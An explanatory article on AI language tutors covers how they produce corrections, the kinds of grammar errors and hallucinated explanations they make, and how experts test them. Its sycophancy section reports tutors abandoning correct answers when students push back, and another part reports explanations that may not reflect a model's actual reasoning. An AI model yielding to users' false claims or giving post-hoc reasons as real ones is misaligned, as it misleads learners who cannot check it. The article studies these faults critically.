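# How reliable AI language tutors are, and why they still need a teacher

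## What is an AI language tutor, and where does a teacher come in?

An AI language tutor is a chatbot or app for practising a foreign language. The learner writes or speaks, and the tutor answers, corrects the learner's sentences or explains grammar. Current tutors run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It produces its replies by making these predictions one after another. Researchers call a learner's first language the L1 and the language being studied the L2.

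Many people use an AI language tutor without a teacher (stand-alone use). In other cases, a teacher sets up the tutor, watches learners use it, or reads the conversations afterwards, which researchers call having a teacher in the loop. The difference matters because someone who needs a sentence corrected will have trouble judging whether the correction is right.

### Three forms of tutor

The simplest form of AI language tutor is a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, noted that language learners mostly used such tools and had to learn how to instruct them. In a Spanish test, Avouris (2025), in *AI Conversational Tutors in Foreign Language Learning*, asked both chatbots by voice to role-play a conversation about technology, correct the learner after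 each turn and keep a record of the mistakes. ChatGPT, using the o4-mini model, gave corrections, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chatted fluently but gave none. The test was one conversation with each chatbot, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, a learner using a general chatbot has to think to ask for corrections and notice if none arrive.

A teacher can write the instructions instead. Google's *Gemini in Classroom* presented Gems, custom versions of Gemini that teachers make for their students. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate tool. The teacher fills in a Purpose and a set of Rules, picks one of six models, and can upload course files. The underlying model is ordinary, but its instructions are the same for every student in the class.

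In a commercial app, the company does this work. In Duolingo's Video Call, the learner talks with Lily, a sarcastic cartoon teenager. Duolingo's Zan Gilani said in heise online's *Duolingo about AI video calls with Lily and more* that Lily ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with no extra training, though Duolingo had added its own memory system.

Apps also add buttons and symbols that give feedback during the conversation. Avouris tried four apps (Talkio, Talkpal, Univerbal and Langua). Talkpal shows a green sign beside a faultless sentence and a yellow one beside a sentence with an error, and the learner can tap the yellow sign for a correction and an explanation. Univerbal has a "Why" option that opens a long grammar note. The company decides whether the tutor corrects mistakes at all. When Duolingo launched Video Call, it told users that "you won't hear her correct your grammar", reasoning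 that a wrong verb ending is fine as long as the other person understands. If the tutor in that app doesn't correct a mistake, the reason may therefore be a design choice rather than a failure of the model.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a beginner in Spanish wants to say "I'm tired today" and types *Hoy soy cansado*. Spanish has two verbs for "to be", *ser* and *estar*, and the learner has picked the wrong one. The sentence should be *Hoy estoy cansado*.

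Before the learner typed anything, the model had a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan wrote one for simulated Spanish lessons. It told the model to act as a natural dialogue partner and ask questions, to keep its grammar and vocabulary at A1 level, to correct the student's mistakes and explain them in detail, and to write everything in Spanish. These instructions conflict, since it is hard for anyone to explain *ser* and *estar* in detail using beginner's Spanish. In the simulations, two of the small open models, Llama and Gemma, sometimes added English translations to their beginner lessons despite the Spanish-only rule.

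A1 is the lowest of the six levels of language ability in the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which dates from 2001. The levels are A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2. A learner at A1 can use everyday expressions, give and ask for simple personal details, and converse if the other person talks slowly. A learner at C2 has mastered the language. The framework mainly describes what people can do with a language, and its short summaries do not list verbs or tenses, so a model told to "stay at A1" has to infer which grammar a beginner can follow.

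When the learner presses send, the software joins the system prompt, all earlier messages and the new sentence into one long text and sends it to the model. It resends the whole history each time because the model keeps no memory of its own between turns. The model then writes a reply piece by piece, choosing likely continuations. In a basic set-up, no separate step looks up *ser* and *estar* in a grammar book. Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) stress in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* that this same process produces both correct and incorrect statements, equally well phrased.

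The reply often follows a set pattern. In Talkio, Avouris found replies made up of some praise, remarks on the errors, a more natural wording and a follow-up question. Our tired beginner might read that the message was clear and that *estoy* fits better than *soy*, followed by a question about work. The beginner's answer is added to the conversation history, and the cycle starts again.

Duolingo adds several steps. While the call is still ringing, a separate request to the model produces Lily's first question. When the designers combined the instructions for that question with all the others, the model often wrote overly complex sentences or left out required vocabulary. During the call, further instructions make the model check whether the learner seems confused or wants to change the subject. Afterwards, the model searches the transcript for facts about the learner, such as having two dogs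 or a degree in architecture, and the software adds them to the instructions for the next call.

### Ways of correcting a sentence

Corrective feedback is any response that tells learners, directly or through a hint, that something they said or wrote is wrong. A tutor could answer *Hoy soy cansado* with a recast, which repeats the sentence correctly without pointing out the change: "Ah, *estás cansado*. Why?" It could prompt the learner to self-correct by saying "Not *soy*. *Hoy*…" and waiting. Or it could explain the correction: "Say *estoy cansado*, because Spanish uses *estar* for a temporary state such as tiredness."

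The case for holding back the right answer goes back to Corder (1967), in *The Significance of Learner's Errors*. Corder argued that learners at every stage use a system, though not yet the right one, and that their errors are evidence of it. Many teachers at the time regarded errors as a sign of poor teaching or an unavoidable nuisance. Corder separated systematic errors from slips, which come from tiredness or lapses of memory and which speakers can usually correct themselves. Teachers can use systematic errors to see how far a learner has got, and researchers can use them to study how people learn. Corder thought that learners also make these errors as a way of testing their guesses about the language.

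On his account, one of the guesses learners make is whether the new language works like the one they already know. English has a single verb "to be", so an English speaker who writes *soy cansado* may be applying the English system to Spanish. Replacing *soy* with *estoy* corrects the sentence but may not change how the learner thinks the verb works.

Corder's example is a child telling his mother about an egg at breakfast. The child says "I showeds him", and the mother asks "You what?" He tries "I showed him", she questions that too, and he arrives at "I seed him". She supplies "saw" only after that. Corder pointed out that if the child had said "I saw him" straight away, nobody could have known whether he had learned the rule or was repeating something he had heard. Making learners look for the right form can therefore teach them more than giving it to them, and it also shows the teacher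 more about what they have learned.

Lyster and Ranta (1997), in *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake*, transcribed 18.3 hours of lessons to see how pupils responded to each kind of feedback. The lessons took place in four primary classrooms near Montreal, where children studied ordinary school subjects in French. The teachers, who were experienced, responded to 62% of the turns that contained an error. Recasts, in which the teacher repeats what the pupil said without the error, made up 55% of their feedback. Pupils reacted to the correction after 31% of recasts and repaired their sentence after 18%. When the teacher used elicitation, such as pausing for the pupil to finish the sentence, a pupil always responded and produced the right form in 46% of cases. Hints about the rule that withheld the answer led to repair in 45%. Explicit correction, where the teacher supplied the right form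 and made clear that the pupil's was wrong, led to repair in 36%. Most explanations from AI tutors would fall into this last group, since they give the answer along with the reason.

These figures measure what pupils said next, not what they remembered a week later. They also depend partly on the teachers' pace, since in three out of four cases where feedback drew no response, the teacher had moved on. Chatbots may create the same problem because their replies so often end in a new question. Šekrst and Kovačić observe that LLMs tend to reformulate the learner's sentence at once, often without inviting the learner to try again. Someone can use a system prompt to request a different approach, but only if they know it is worth requesting.

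### From keywords to LLMs

Chatbots for language practice are older than LLMs. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA played a psychiatrist by matching patterns in what people typed. ALICEBOT, a later program of the same kind, stored more than 20,000 patterns, each with a reply template. *The Study of the Application of a Keywords-based Chatbot System* (Jia, 2003) reports how language learners, mostly Chinese students, used ALICEBOT online. Over two months in 2002, it had 1,256 users, counted by internet address. About 88% of them used it on only one day, and 62% stopped after ten exchanges or fewer.

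Jia put much of the blame on the program's pattern matching. The pattern "ARE YOU A *" accepts any words in place of the star, so the program answered both "are you a little boy?" and "are you a come?" with a randomly chosen yes, no or maybe. Jia asked how a system without grammatical knowledge could teach a person a language. The study counted visits and comments and did not measure learning, but the objection hardly depends on that measurement, because a program that accepts "are you a come?" cannot tell a learner that the question is ungrammatical.

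Petrović and Jovanović (2020), in *Conversational agents for learning foreign languages a survey*, found only four chatbots they could properly test: Mondly, Andy, Babbel and Lanny. All four still followed predefined dialogues. Mondly offered three possible answers to a greeting, and if the user was slow to ask a question of their own, it went on to the next line. Petrović and Jovanović concluded that such chatbots should work with language professionals and not replace them. They based this judgement on trying the apps, not on a classroom trial.

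By 2022, conversation with AI tutors was less scripted, but correction was still a separate task. *Using Chatbots to Teach Languages* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that paired a conversational model, guided by steps that experts had laid out, with a second model that listed the learner's grammar errors after the chat. A hundred people tried it and rated its usefulness 4.3 out of 5, though one complained that "the bot does not listen to me".

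OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. A single model could now talk about any subject, correct the learner's sentences and explain the corrections, and anyone could change how it did this by writing instructions in ordinary language. Three months later, Klimova, Pikhart and Al-Obaydi (2024), in *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for foreign language education*, had 91 Czech university students try it on tasks that included explaining the English articles. The students were impressed, but some said a teacher explains better because a teacher can explain a point in several ways, while the chatbot tended to repeat itself when they asked it to rephrase. They used the ChatGPT of early 2023, which is far behind current models.

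Jia's objection does not apply to LLMs as it stands, since they learn a great deal of grammar from their training text, but their ability to teach remains doubtful. Šekrst and Kovačić gave recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models twenty sentences with errors typical of learners of specialist English. They found the surface corrections impressive, but the explanations often lacked the terminology and subject knowledge that good teaching needs.

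### Where a teacher can act

A teacher can first step in before anyone uses the tutor, by choosing its instructions, materials and level. In the tool that Riahi and colleagues built, the teacher's Purpose and Rules go straight into the system prompt. If the teacher uploads files and turns on file search, the software splits them into 1,000-character passages, finds those closest in meaning to the student's question and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A Spanish teacher could upload the current unit's vocabulary and add a rule that the tutor must let students try *ser* and *estar* again before it gives the answer.

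The model may not follow the teacher's instructions. Riahi and colleagues gave 27 American middle-school teachers about an hour to build and test chatbots for science or computational thinking. The chatbots' replies matched the teachers' rules in 70.4% of cases and the teachers' stated purpose in 59.3%. These were first attempts, and they weren't for language teaching, so the exact figures may not apply to language tutors. They are still a good reason for teachers to spend some time using the tutor as a student would, including making deliberate errors, before giving the class access.

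While students use an AI tutor, a teacher can walk round the room, look at screens and step in when an explanation is wrong or far above a student's level. Software can help with part of this. In *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*, Mennuti (2026) announced controls that let teachers lock students' Chromebooks to Gemini's Guided Learning mode during class and keep their work in view. These controls do not check whether the tutor's Spanish is correct, and one teacher cannot read thirty conversations at once.

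A teacher who reads the transcript after a session can correct a wrong explanation in the next lesson, or notice that half the class confuses *ser* and *estar*. By then the students have seen the wrong answer and may have practised it. Google (2026) has announced summaries that show teachers how students interact with the chatbots their teachers set up. These would save reading time but might not reveal a faulty grammar rule. The quality of the record varies between tools. Univerbal and Langua gave Avouris transcripts with corrections marked in them, while Talkio's final assessment did not refer to particular sentences. The transcripts of the voice conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini left out parts of what had been said.

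## What mistakes do these tutors make, and what causes them?

An AI language tutor can state something false about the language, give a wrong reason for a valid correction, miss an error, change a sentence that was fine, contradict an earlier answer, or malfunction. These mistakes have different causes, and a better model is more likely to help with some than with others.

### The kinds of mistake

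The simplest mistake is a false statement about grammar, a word or the culture. A tutor might claim that Spanish *embarazada* means "embarrassed" (it means "pregnant"), or tell a beginner in German that *du* is the polite way to address a bank clerk (it is *Sie*). Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a fluent, confident statement that is false or has no basis. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded a real example in *FEANEL*. They gave models English essays by pupils, with teachers' corrections, and asked for an analysis of each error. One pupil had written "clothes is very check now", meaning "cheap". GPT-4o described *check* as an adjective with the wrong meaning, although it is a verb or a noun.

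The correction in that case was right, which makes the false explanation harder to notice. *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports similar cases in German. The researchers gave GPT-4 learners' sentences with the corrected versions, and teachers checked its explanations. One learner had written *mit 2 Zimmer* ("with 2 rooms"), which should be *mit 2 Zimmern*. GPT-4 explained that German uses the dative case to indicate the number of rooms, but it is the preposition *mit* that requires the dative. A learner who believed GPT-4 might then write *ich habe 2 Zimmern* ("I have 2 rooms") instead of *ich habe 2 Zimmer*.

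Another learner had put the verb *entwickelt* ("develops") straight after the subject in a clause beginning with *dass* ("that"), where the verb belongs at the end. GPT-4's explanation was that the verb had to move because German verbs come after the subject, which is the rule the learner had followed. The teachers accepted most of GPT-4's explanations, and the 2023 model was far weaker than current ones.

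A missed error is a learner's mistake that the tutor leaves uncorrected. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences meant to trick models in 30 languages. Three of the five models tested accepted the Finnish sentence *Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen* ("We were supposed to go to Thailand"), which has the wrong ending on its last word. The correct form is *Thaimaahan*. The linguists kept only sentences that fooled at least two of the five models, so these are unusually hard. The same models do far better on ordinary errors.

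Tutors can also miss errors of register, where the vocabulary or style doesn't suit the setting. In the test by Šekrst and Kovačić, one sentence attributed the colour of tomatoes to "a fat-liking colored substance". GPT-4o made small style changes but kept the phrase, though a biologist would write "fat-soluble pigment".

A false correction is a change to something already correct, presented as fixing an error. Adding *Yo* to a learner's *Estoy cansado* because "the subject is missing" would be a false correction, since Spanish usually drops the pronoun. Song and colleagues found a nonexistent error in GPT-4's feedback on *Bitte antworten sreiben Sie?*, a garbled request to answer and write. GPT-4's explanation was that *Sie* had moved, but it was the last word in both the original and the corrected sentence.

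A milder form of this mistake is rewriting too much. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), a study of Japanese pupils writing English with a chatbot, cites earlier findings that models may change more than necessary and lose the learner's structure. Each change may be defensible, but the learner can't tell which ones corrected errors and which were stylistic.

Šekrst and Kovačić found that GPT-4o sometimes corrected the same sentence inconsistently. They gave it "Neither the results nor the methodology suggests that the hypothesis are correct" twelve times, with different settings. The clear error is *hypothesis are*. The verb *suggests* is arguable, because one rule matches it to the nearer noun and another treats the two nouns together as plural. GPT-4o wrote *suggest* six times and *suggests* six times, without mentioning that there were two rules. Its corrections to the other fourteen grammar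 sentences were identical every time, but it produced eight different versions of one of the sentences with unscientific wording in twelve runs.

Some failures are purely technical. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When Šekrst and Kovačić capped replies at 1,500 tokens, GPT-5 returned nothing for 15 of 20 sentences because it had used them all on hidden reasoning. In two replies, Gemini 3 Pro stopped acting as a teacher and printed its working notes, including one about its "Teacher Persona".

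Small models can make stranger mistakes. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When correcting German, SmolLM switched to English and began 556 answers with the same phrase about the 1960s. Another model, TowerLLM, sometimes copied the instruction into its answer.

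### Why models state false things confidently

False statements begin with how a model learns. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it processes a huge body of text and adjusts until it gives high probability to similar text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can do the sorting after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write some invalid statements. The exact result is

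err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the model's error rate when it writes statements, and err_sort is its error rate when it sorts statements into valid and invalid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible-sounding valid and invalid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. The last two terms are often small, so the writing error rate is at least about twice the sorting error rate.

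Telling correct statements from incorrect ones is hardest when there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

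The -s in *she works* follows a pattern that a model has met countless times. The gender of a rare German noun is closer to an isolated fact, like a person's birthday, that has to be come across to be known. If the argument carries over to grammar, models should be most reliable on common rules and least reliable on isolated exceptions. Šekrst and Kovačić's results fit the first half of this prediction, since all six models they tested corrected nearly every common English error.

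A model could still admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the way developers score models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings can reward models for confidently making things up. An AI tutor trained this way may guess a noun's gender when an unsure teacher would look it up.

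Models may also miss errors because they learn from what people write, and people make mistakes. The Czech verb *vyvarovat se* ("avoid") takes the genitive case, but one of the linguists' sentences used the dative, which the similar verb *vyhnout se* takes. Three of five models accepted the sentence. Burkert and colleagues think models often treat such errors as normal because native speakers make them too. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that models accepted wrong sentences more often than they rejected correct ones.

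Models also have much less text to learn from in some languages. English makes up 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, compared with 6% for German, 0.37% for Finnish and 0.04% for Icelandic. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and the amount of meaning preserved correlated strongly with each language's share of the archive (0.86 on a logarithmic scale). Maltese did much better than its tiny share would predict, probably because, as an official EU language, it has many carefully translated documents. This suggests that the quality of the text matters as well as the quantity.

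### Why the same question gets different answers

Before writing each token, the model gives every possible next token a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, with likelier tokens winning more often. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

In this formula, p_i is the probability of option i, z_i is its score and T is the temperature. The sum on the bottom runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1.

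Suppose the model has just written "neither the results nor the method" and only two continuations are possible, *suggests* with a score of 2.4 and *suggest* with 2.0. These scores are invented. At a temperature of 1, exp(2.4) is about 11.0 and exp(2.0) about 7.4, so *suggests* has a probability of 11.0/18.4, or 60%. At other temperatures the gap of 0.4 between the scores grows or shrinks:

| Temperature | Gap divided by temperature | *suggests* | *suggest* | Chance that two learners get different answers |
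|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 50% |

If the gap were 5 instead of 0.4, the model would choose the higher-scoring form more than 99% of the time at a temperature of 1. That would explain why GPT-4o's corrections varied for *suggest* but were identical for the other grammar sentences. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent but not more accurate. If the wrong form has the higher score, the model will produce it almost every time at a very low temperature.

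At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, yet its answers can still vary. Burkert and colleagues explain that the chips add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling at once. The resulting tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and the rest of the reply then follows from that token. GPT-4o's six-six split showed no clear link to temperature, although twelve runs are too few to rule one out. Learners can't change the temperature in the ordinary ChatGPT app.

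The wording of a request also affects the corrections, because the scores depend on all the text so far. With a general instruction to correct a learner's sentence, GPT-4o found 4 of 18 places where a scientific term was needed. When Šekrst and Kovačić told it that the student was taking a food science course and had just studied lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, it found 17. They credit the added context, but the new instruction also explicitly asked the model to look for informal words in place of technical ones, so the test cannot separate the two effects. It also covered only five sentences.

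Ye and colleagues saw a smaller change when they added definitions and an example to their instructions. The share of errors that GPT-4o labelled correctly in younger pupils' essays rose from 62% to 67%. The order in which models did the parts of the task also affected the results.

### When the learner disputes a correction

A learner's objection can also make a tutor change a right answer to a wrong one. If the tutor corrects *soy cansado* to *estoy cansado*, our beginner might reply, "But I have *soy* in my notes," and the tutor may then accept *soy*. Models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

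Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, used scripted students to test whether tutors give way when a student defends a mistake. The student states a misconception, then pushes back after the tutor responds, and the tutor responds again. To push back, the student cites an authority such as class notes, asks the tutor not to say they are wrong, or uses advanced jargon that doesn't apply. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave way in about 14% of cases. GPT-5.2 gave way most often when the student asked not to be told they were wrong (18%) or cited an authority (17%), and Claude when the student used jargon (18%).

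The true rates may be somewhat higher. Two language models did the first round of marking, and GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as faulty. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the disagreements between the models. They also checked 98 replies that both models had passed, and judged that the tutor had given way in ten of them. The figures may not hold for languages, because the subjects were mathematics, economics, computer science and three natural sciences. Both companies have also released stronger models since then.

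The probable cause is again training on human preferences. Developers train models to give answers people like, and people tend to like agreement. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too agreeable.

But a tutor is sometimes right to give way. If it changes "the committee have decided" to "has decided", the learner can fairly object that British English allows both. A good tutor would accept that objection but hold firm on *soy cansado*. To do both, it has to know the grammar as well as resist pressure.

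Even when a tutor doesn't give in to a learner's mistaken claim, it may disagree too vaguely. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false claims in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Models that disagreed tended to do so indirectly and mix in agreement, especially in Hindi and Yoruba. An experiment with 300 people suggested that such replies may leave the false belief in place. For example, a tutor might reply, "Good point, *soy* is very common, though *estoy* might sound more natural here." This contains the right form, but a beginner could easily conclude that both are acceptable.

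### Why an explanation may not be the real reason

Learners assume that the reason a teacher gives for a correction is why the teacher made it, but this may not be true of a model. In the German test, GPT-4 was given corrections it had not made and wrote a plausible reason for each.

Much the same can happen when a tutor corrects the sentence itself. Šekrst and Kovačić asked for the corrected sentence first and the explanation last. The model writes its explanation as a continuation of text that already includes the correction, so it can give a reason that fits the correction but played no part in choosing it. They say flatly that a model does not know why it chose one correction over another, though they didn't test this.

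Other studies show that a model's ability to use a language can differ from its ability to reason about it. *Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes* is grammatical, while *A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes* is not, because *ever* has to fall within the scope of *only*. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which writes fluent English, reasoned about the pair and chose the ungrammatical sentence. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models often answered a question wrongly even though they got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately. A tutor might therefore state the rule for *ser* and *estar* correctly and still misapply it in the next sentence.

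Reasoning models write out working before they answer. Gemini 3 Pro accidentally printed some of these notes, including "But 'methodology' is closer. So 'suggests' is correct." Those words came before the answer, so they could have influenced it. Learners normally see only the explanation written afterwards.

### What better models can and can't fix

Some of these faults are shrinking. Raising the token limit from 1,500 to 4,096 let GPT-5 answer 19 of the 20 sentences. Languages with little training text are also catching up. The average score for the ten least-resourced languages rose from 0.33 with the oldest models to 0.51 with the newest on the translation test by Burkert and colleagues, where 1 is a perfect score.

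Reasoning helps in many cases but can also do harm. In one set of tests in *HalluWorld* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated in 6% to 21% of answers and standard models in 26% to 57%. The comparison favored the reasoning models because they could write up to 16,384 tokens, while the others could write only 256. Questions that required admitting uncertainty remained the hardest for nearly all the models. On Burkert and colleagues' hard grammar sentences, reasoning raised most models' scores but cut Grok 4.20's accuracy from 60% to 49%.

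Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inherent in the design of language models. Šekrst and Kovačić attribute it to that design, because a model has no component that checks facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can avoid false statements by saying "I don't know", and that developers could encourage this by changing how they score tests.

Evidence from programming suggests that newer models don't necessarily make fewer mistakes. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five newer models recommended software packages that don't exist. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, compared with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in an earlier study, from 2024. The five did not include the strongest models now available. Package names are also more arbitrary than grammar, much like birthdays, so accuracy on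 common grammar rules may well improve faster.

A tutor's answers vary because the model samples them. A better model can widen the gap between its scores for a right and a wrong form, but where usage is divided, as with *suggest* and *suggests*, the scores should stay close. The remedy in those cases is to tell the learner that both forms exist, as GPT-5 did when it explained that reversing the two nouns would allow the plural verb.

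A tutor also lacks some of the information it needs. A learner of German who writes *ein Termin* instead of *einen Termin* ("an appointment") may not know that the noun is masculine, or may not know the accusative case. The sentence looks the same either way, so Song and colleagues had their system give both reasons. Even an excellent model would have to ask the learner which one applies.

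## How do experts test a language tutor?

Learners can't easily check a tutor, so teachers, linguists and others who already know the language have to do it. The quickest way is to spend an hour using the tutor. With more time and money, they can mark its answers to sentences they have prepared, read its conversations with real learners, or mark thousands of answers against a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer).

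### Trying the tutor out

A short trial shows whether the tutor corrects any mistakes, follows its instructions and is easy to use. Avouris found in one conversation that Gemini chatted without correcting mistakes.

Trials by learners are much weaker evidence of accuracy. In *Assessing the Usability of ChatGPT for Formal English Language Learning*, Shaikh, Yayilgan and colleagues (2023) gave ten students at a Norwegian university an hour with ChatGPT, divided equally between conversation, writing, grammar and vocabulary. The students then filled in questionnaires about its usefulness and ease of use, and Shaikh and colleagues concluded that it was an effective tool for learning English. But nobody checked ChatGPT's corrections, so a student who received a fluent but false explanation could still have given ChatGPT top ratings.

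Experts can spot a false explanation, but a few conversations cover only a fraction of what learners will type. In *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, Alimardani and Jane (2025) tested a law chatbot extensively before each class at the University of Wollongong, sometimes changing its instructions more than 20 times. They still didn't anticipate one order in which students might give a two-part answer, and the chatbot accepted an imprecise answer as correct when it was given that way.

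### Marking answers to prepared sentences

A more systematic tester writes sentences with known errors, gives each one to the tutor and marks the reply. This shows immediately which errors the tutor missed. The set should also include correct sentences, because otherwise a tutor that changes every sentence may look better than it is.

Explanations take more work to mark than corrections. Software can compare a corrected sentence with a model answer, but automatic metrics can't judge whether an explanation is accurate, so Šekrst and Kovačić also used human raters for their twenty sentences. In the German test, Song and colleagues had two teachers check GPT-4's explanations for four kinds of mistake, including leaving out errors, describing errors that weren't there and labelling errors wrongly.

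This kind of test can also show where in the system a fault began. Of the 15 nonexistent errors in the German explanations, 12 came from an earlier step, when the system listed the differences between the learner's sentence and the corrected one. GPT-4 added only two while writing the explanations. Song and colleagues treated their count of omitted errors as a minimum, presumably because a teacher can overlook an omission too.

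A tutor can do well on a small set of test sentences by luck. One that mishandles 14% of sentences of a certain kind still has about a 5% chance of getting twenty out of twenty right. Prepared sentences also contain only the errors that the tester thought of. The tester usually presents each sentence on its own, so the test doesn't show whether the tutor would back down when a learner objects or contradict itself five minutes later.

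### Reading whole transcripts

Transcripts of real use contain the half-finished sentences, misunderstandings and objections that a tester might not invent. They also show whether the tutor contradicts itself from one reply to the next. Experts need far more time to review transcripts than invented tests, and they have to find the learner's errors before judging how the tutor handled them.

A study of a programming course offers a good model for testing language tutors. Shin, Li and colleagues, in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, had two experts mark 249 exchanges between students and a chatbot. The experts judged separately whether each reply identified the student's mistake, located it, offered guidance, gave accurate guidance and suggested correct next steps. The chatbot had the most difficulty identifying and locating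 mistakes, and the least with accuracy and next steps. A reply can therefore be accurate and still miss the student's problem, as it would if a language tutor correctly explained *ser* and *estar* to a learner whose error was a wrong adjective ending.

Experts also differ in how strict they are. If a strict teacher marks one tutor's transcripts and a lenient teacher marks another's, the second tutor will look better even if the two are equally good. Shin and colleagues dealt with this by estimating strictness along with everything else. Leaving out their terms for the student's question, the model is

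log(p / (1 − p)) = quality − difficulty − severity

Here p is the probability that a rater passes a reply on one criterion. If the reply's quality exceeds the criterion's difficulty by 1, a rater of average severity (0) passes it 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 passes it 50% of the time. The two experts were about equally strict, which a plain average of their marks could not have shown.

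Even a large set of transcripts may contain few examples of an unusual situation. Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026), in *SIT-Eval*, point out that a tutor with millions of users will meet such situations thousands of times a day. They had a language model play a maths student and choose at random from nine kinds of behaviour, such as getting distracted, so that rare kinds came up as often as common ones.

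They also marked every turn separately, because a tutor can lead a student to the right answer while giving away steps too early, and a single mark for the whole conversation may hide that. Models with similar overall scores differed widely on individual rules. All eight models had the most trouble with clarifying ambiguous messages and asking questions that guide the student. The drawback is that a language model plays the student, and when it plays a beginner in Spanish, it may not make the mistakes that real beginners make.

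### Why the unit of counting matters

A tutor's error rate depends on whether the tester counts corrections, answers or conversations. Suppose a tutor gets 2% of its corrections wrong, makes three corrections in each answer and gives ten answers in a conversation. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n corrections is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 6% for an answer (n = 3) and 45% for a conversation (n = 30).

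| What the tester counts | Corrections in each | Share with at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 1 | 2% |
| Answers | 3 | 6% |
| Conversations | 30 | 45% |

Mistakes tend to cluster because a tutor that misunderstands a rule may get it wrong repeatedly. The same number of mistakes then falls in fewer conversations, which lowers the rate per conversation. Learners can use that rate to judge how likely they are to meet a mistake in one sitting, and the rate per correction to judge how far to trust any one correction.

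*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports on a mock statistics exam that 70 students took. An LLM gave feedback 2,389 times, and 7% of it contained errors, but 25 of the exam's 38 tasks received faulty feedback at least once. Alimardani and Jane counted errors by conversation. In the three harder test cycles of their law tutor, which ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, 40% to 54% of students' chats contained faulty feedback.

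How testers define a mistake also affects how many they count. Alimardani and Jane counted it as a mistake when the chatbot praised an incomplete answer before supplying the full one, but not when it gave the answer away too soon. Someone testing a language tutor has to make similar decisions about cases such as a reply that gives the right form but doesn't make clear that the learner's was wrong.

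### L2-Bench: a rubric for 1,000 tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark for teaching English as a second language. Most of the team works at Oxford University Press. Its 1,000 tasks cover 12 competencies: planning courses, lessons and activities, managing a class, presenting language points, holding a conversation, evaluating a learner's performance, giving feedback, tracking progress, dealing with learners' emotions, creating tests and advising teachers.

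The tasks cover much more than tutoring. Teachers ask the question in 71% of them and learners in only 9%. A typical request from a teacher is for a 45-minute lesson plan for teenagers at B1 level, built around a text about AI in music. Other tasks vary the country, the learners' age, the class size or the equipment available.

Each task has a list of pass/fail criteria with weights from −10 to +10. Some criteria belong to that task, some to every task on the same skill, and some to the whole benchmark. Negative weights are penalties for things an answer should avoid. The score is

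score = total weight of the criteria that apply to the answer / total of the positive weights

In one task, a learner who reads and writes English well but panics when speaking it asks why. An answer can earn up to 40 points: 8 for explaining the anxiety, 7 for suggesting ways to manage it, 7 for showing empathy, 5 for building the learner's belief in their own ability, 4 for helping them manage their own learning, and 9 for using language at the right level. An answer that does everything except help learners manage their own learning scores 36 points, or 90%. If it is also culturally insensitive, it loses 10 more points and scores 65%.

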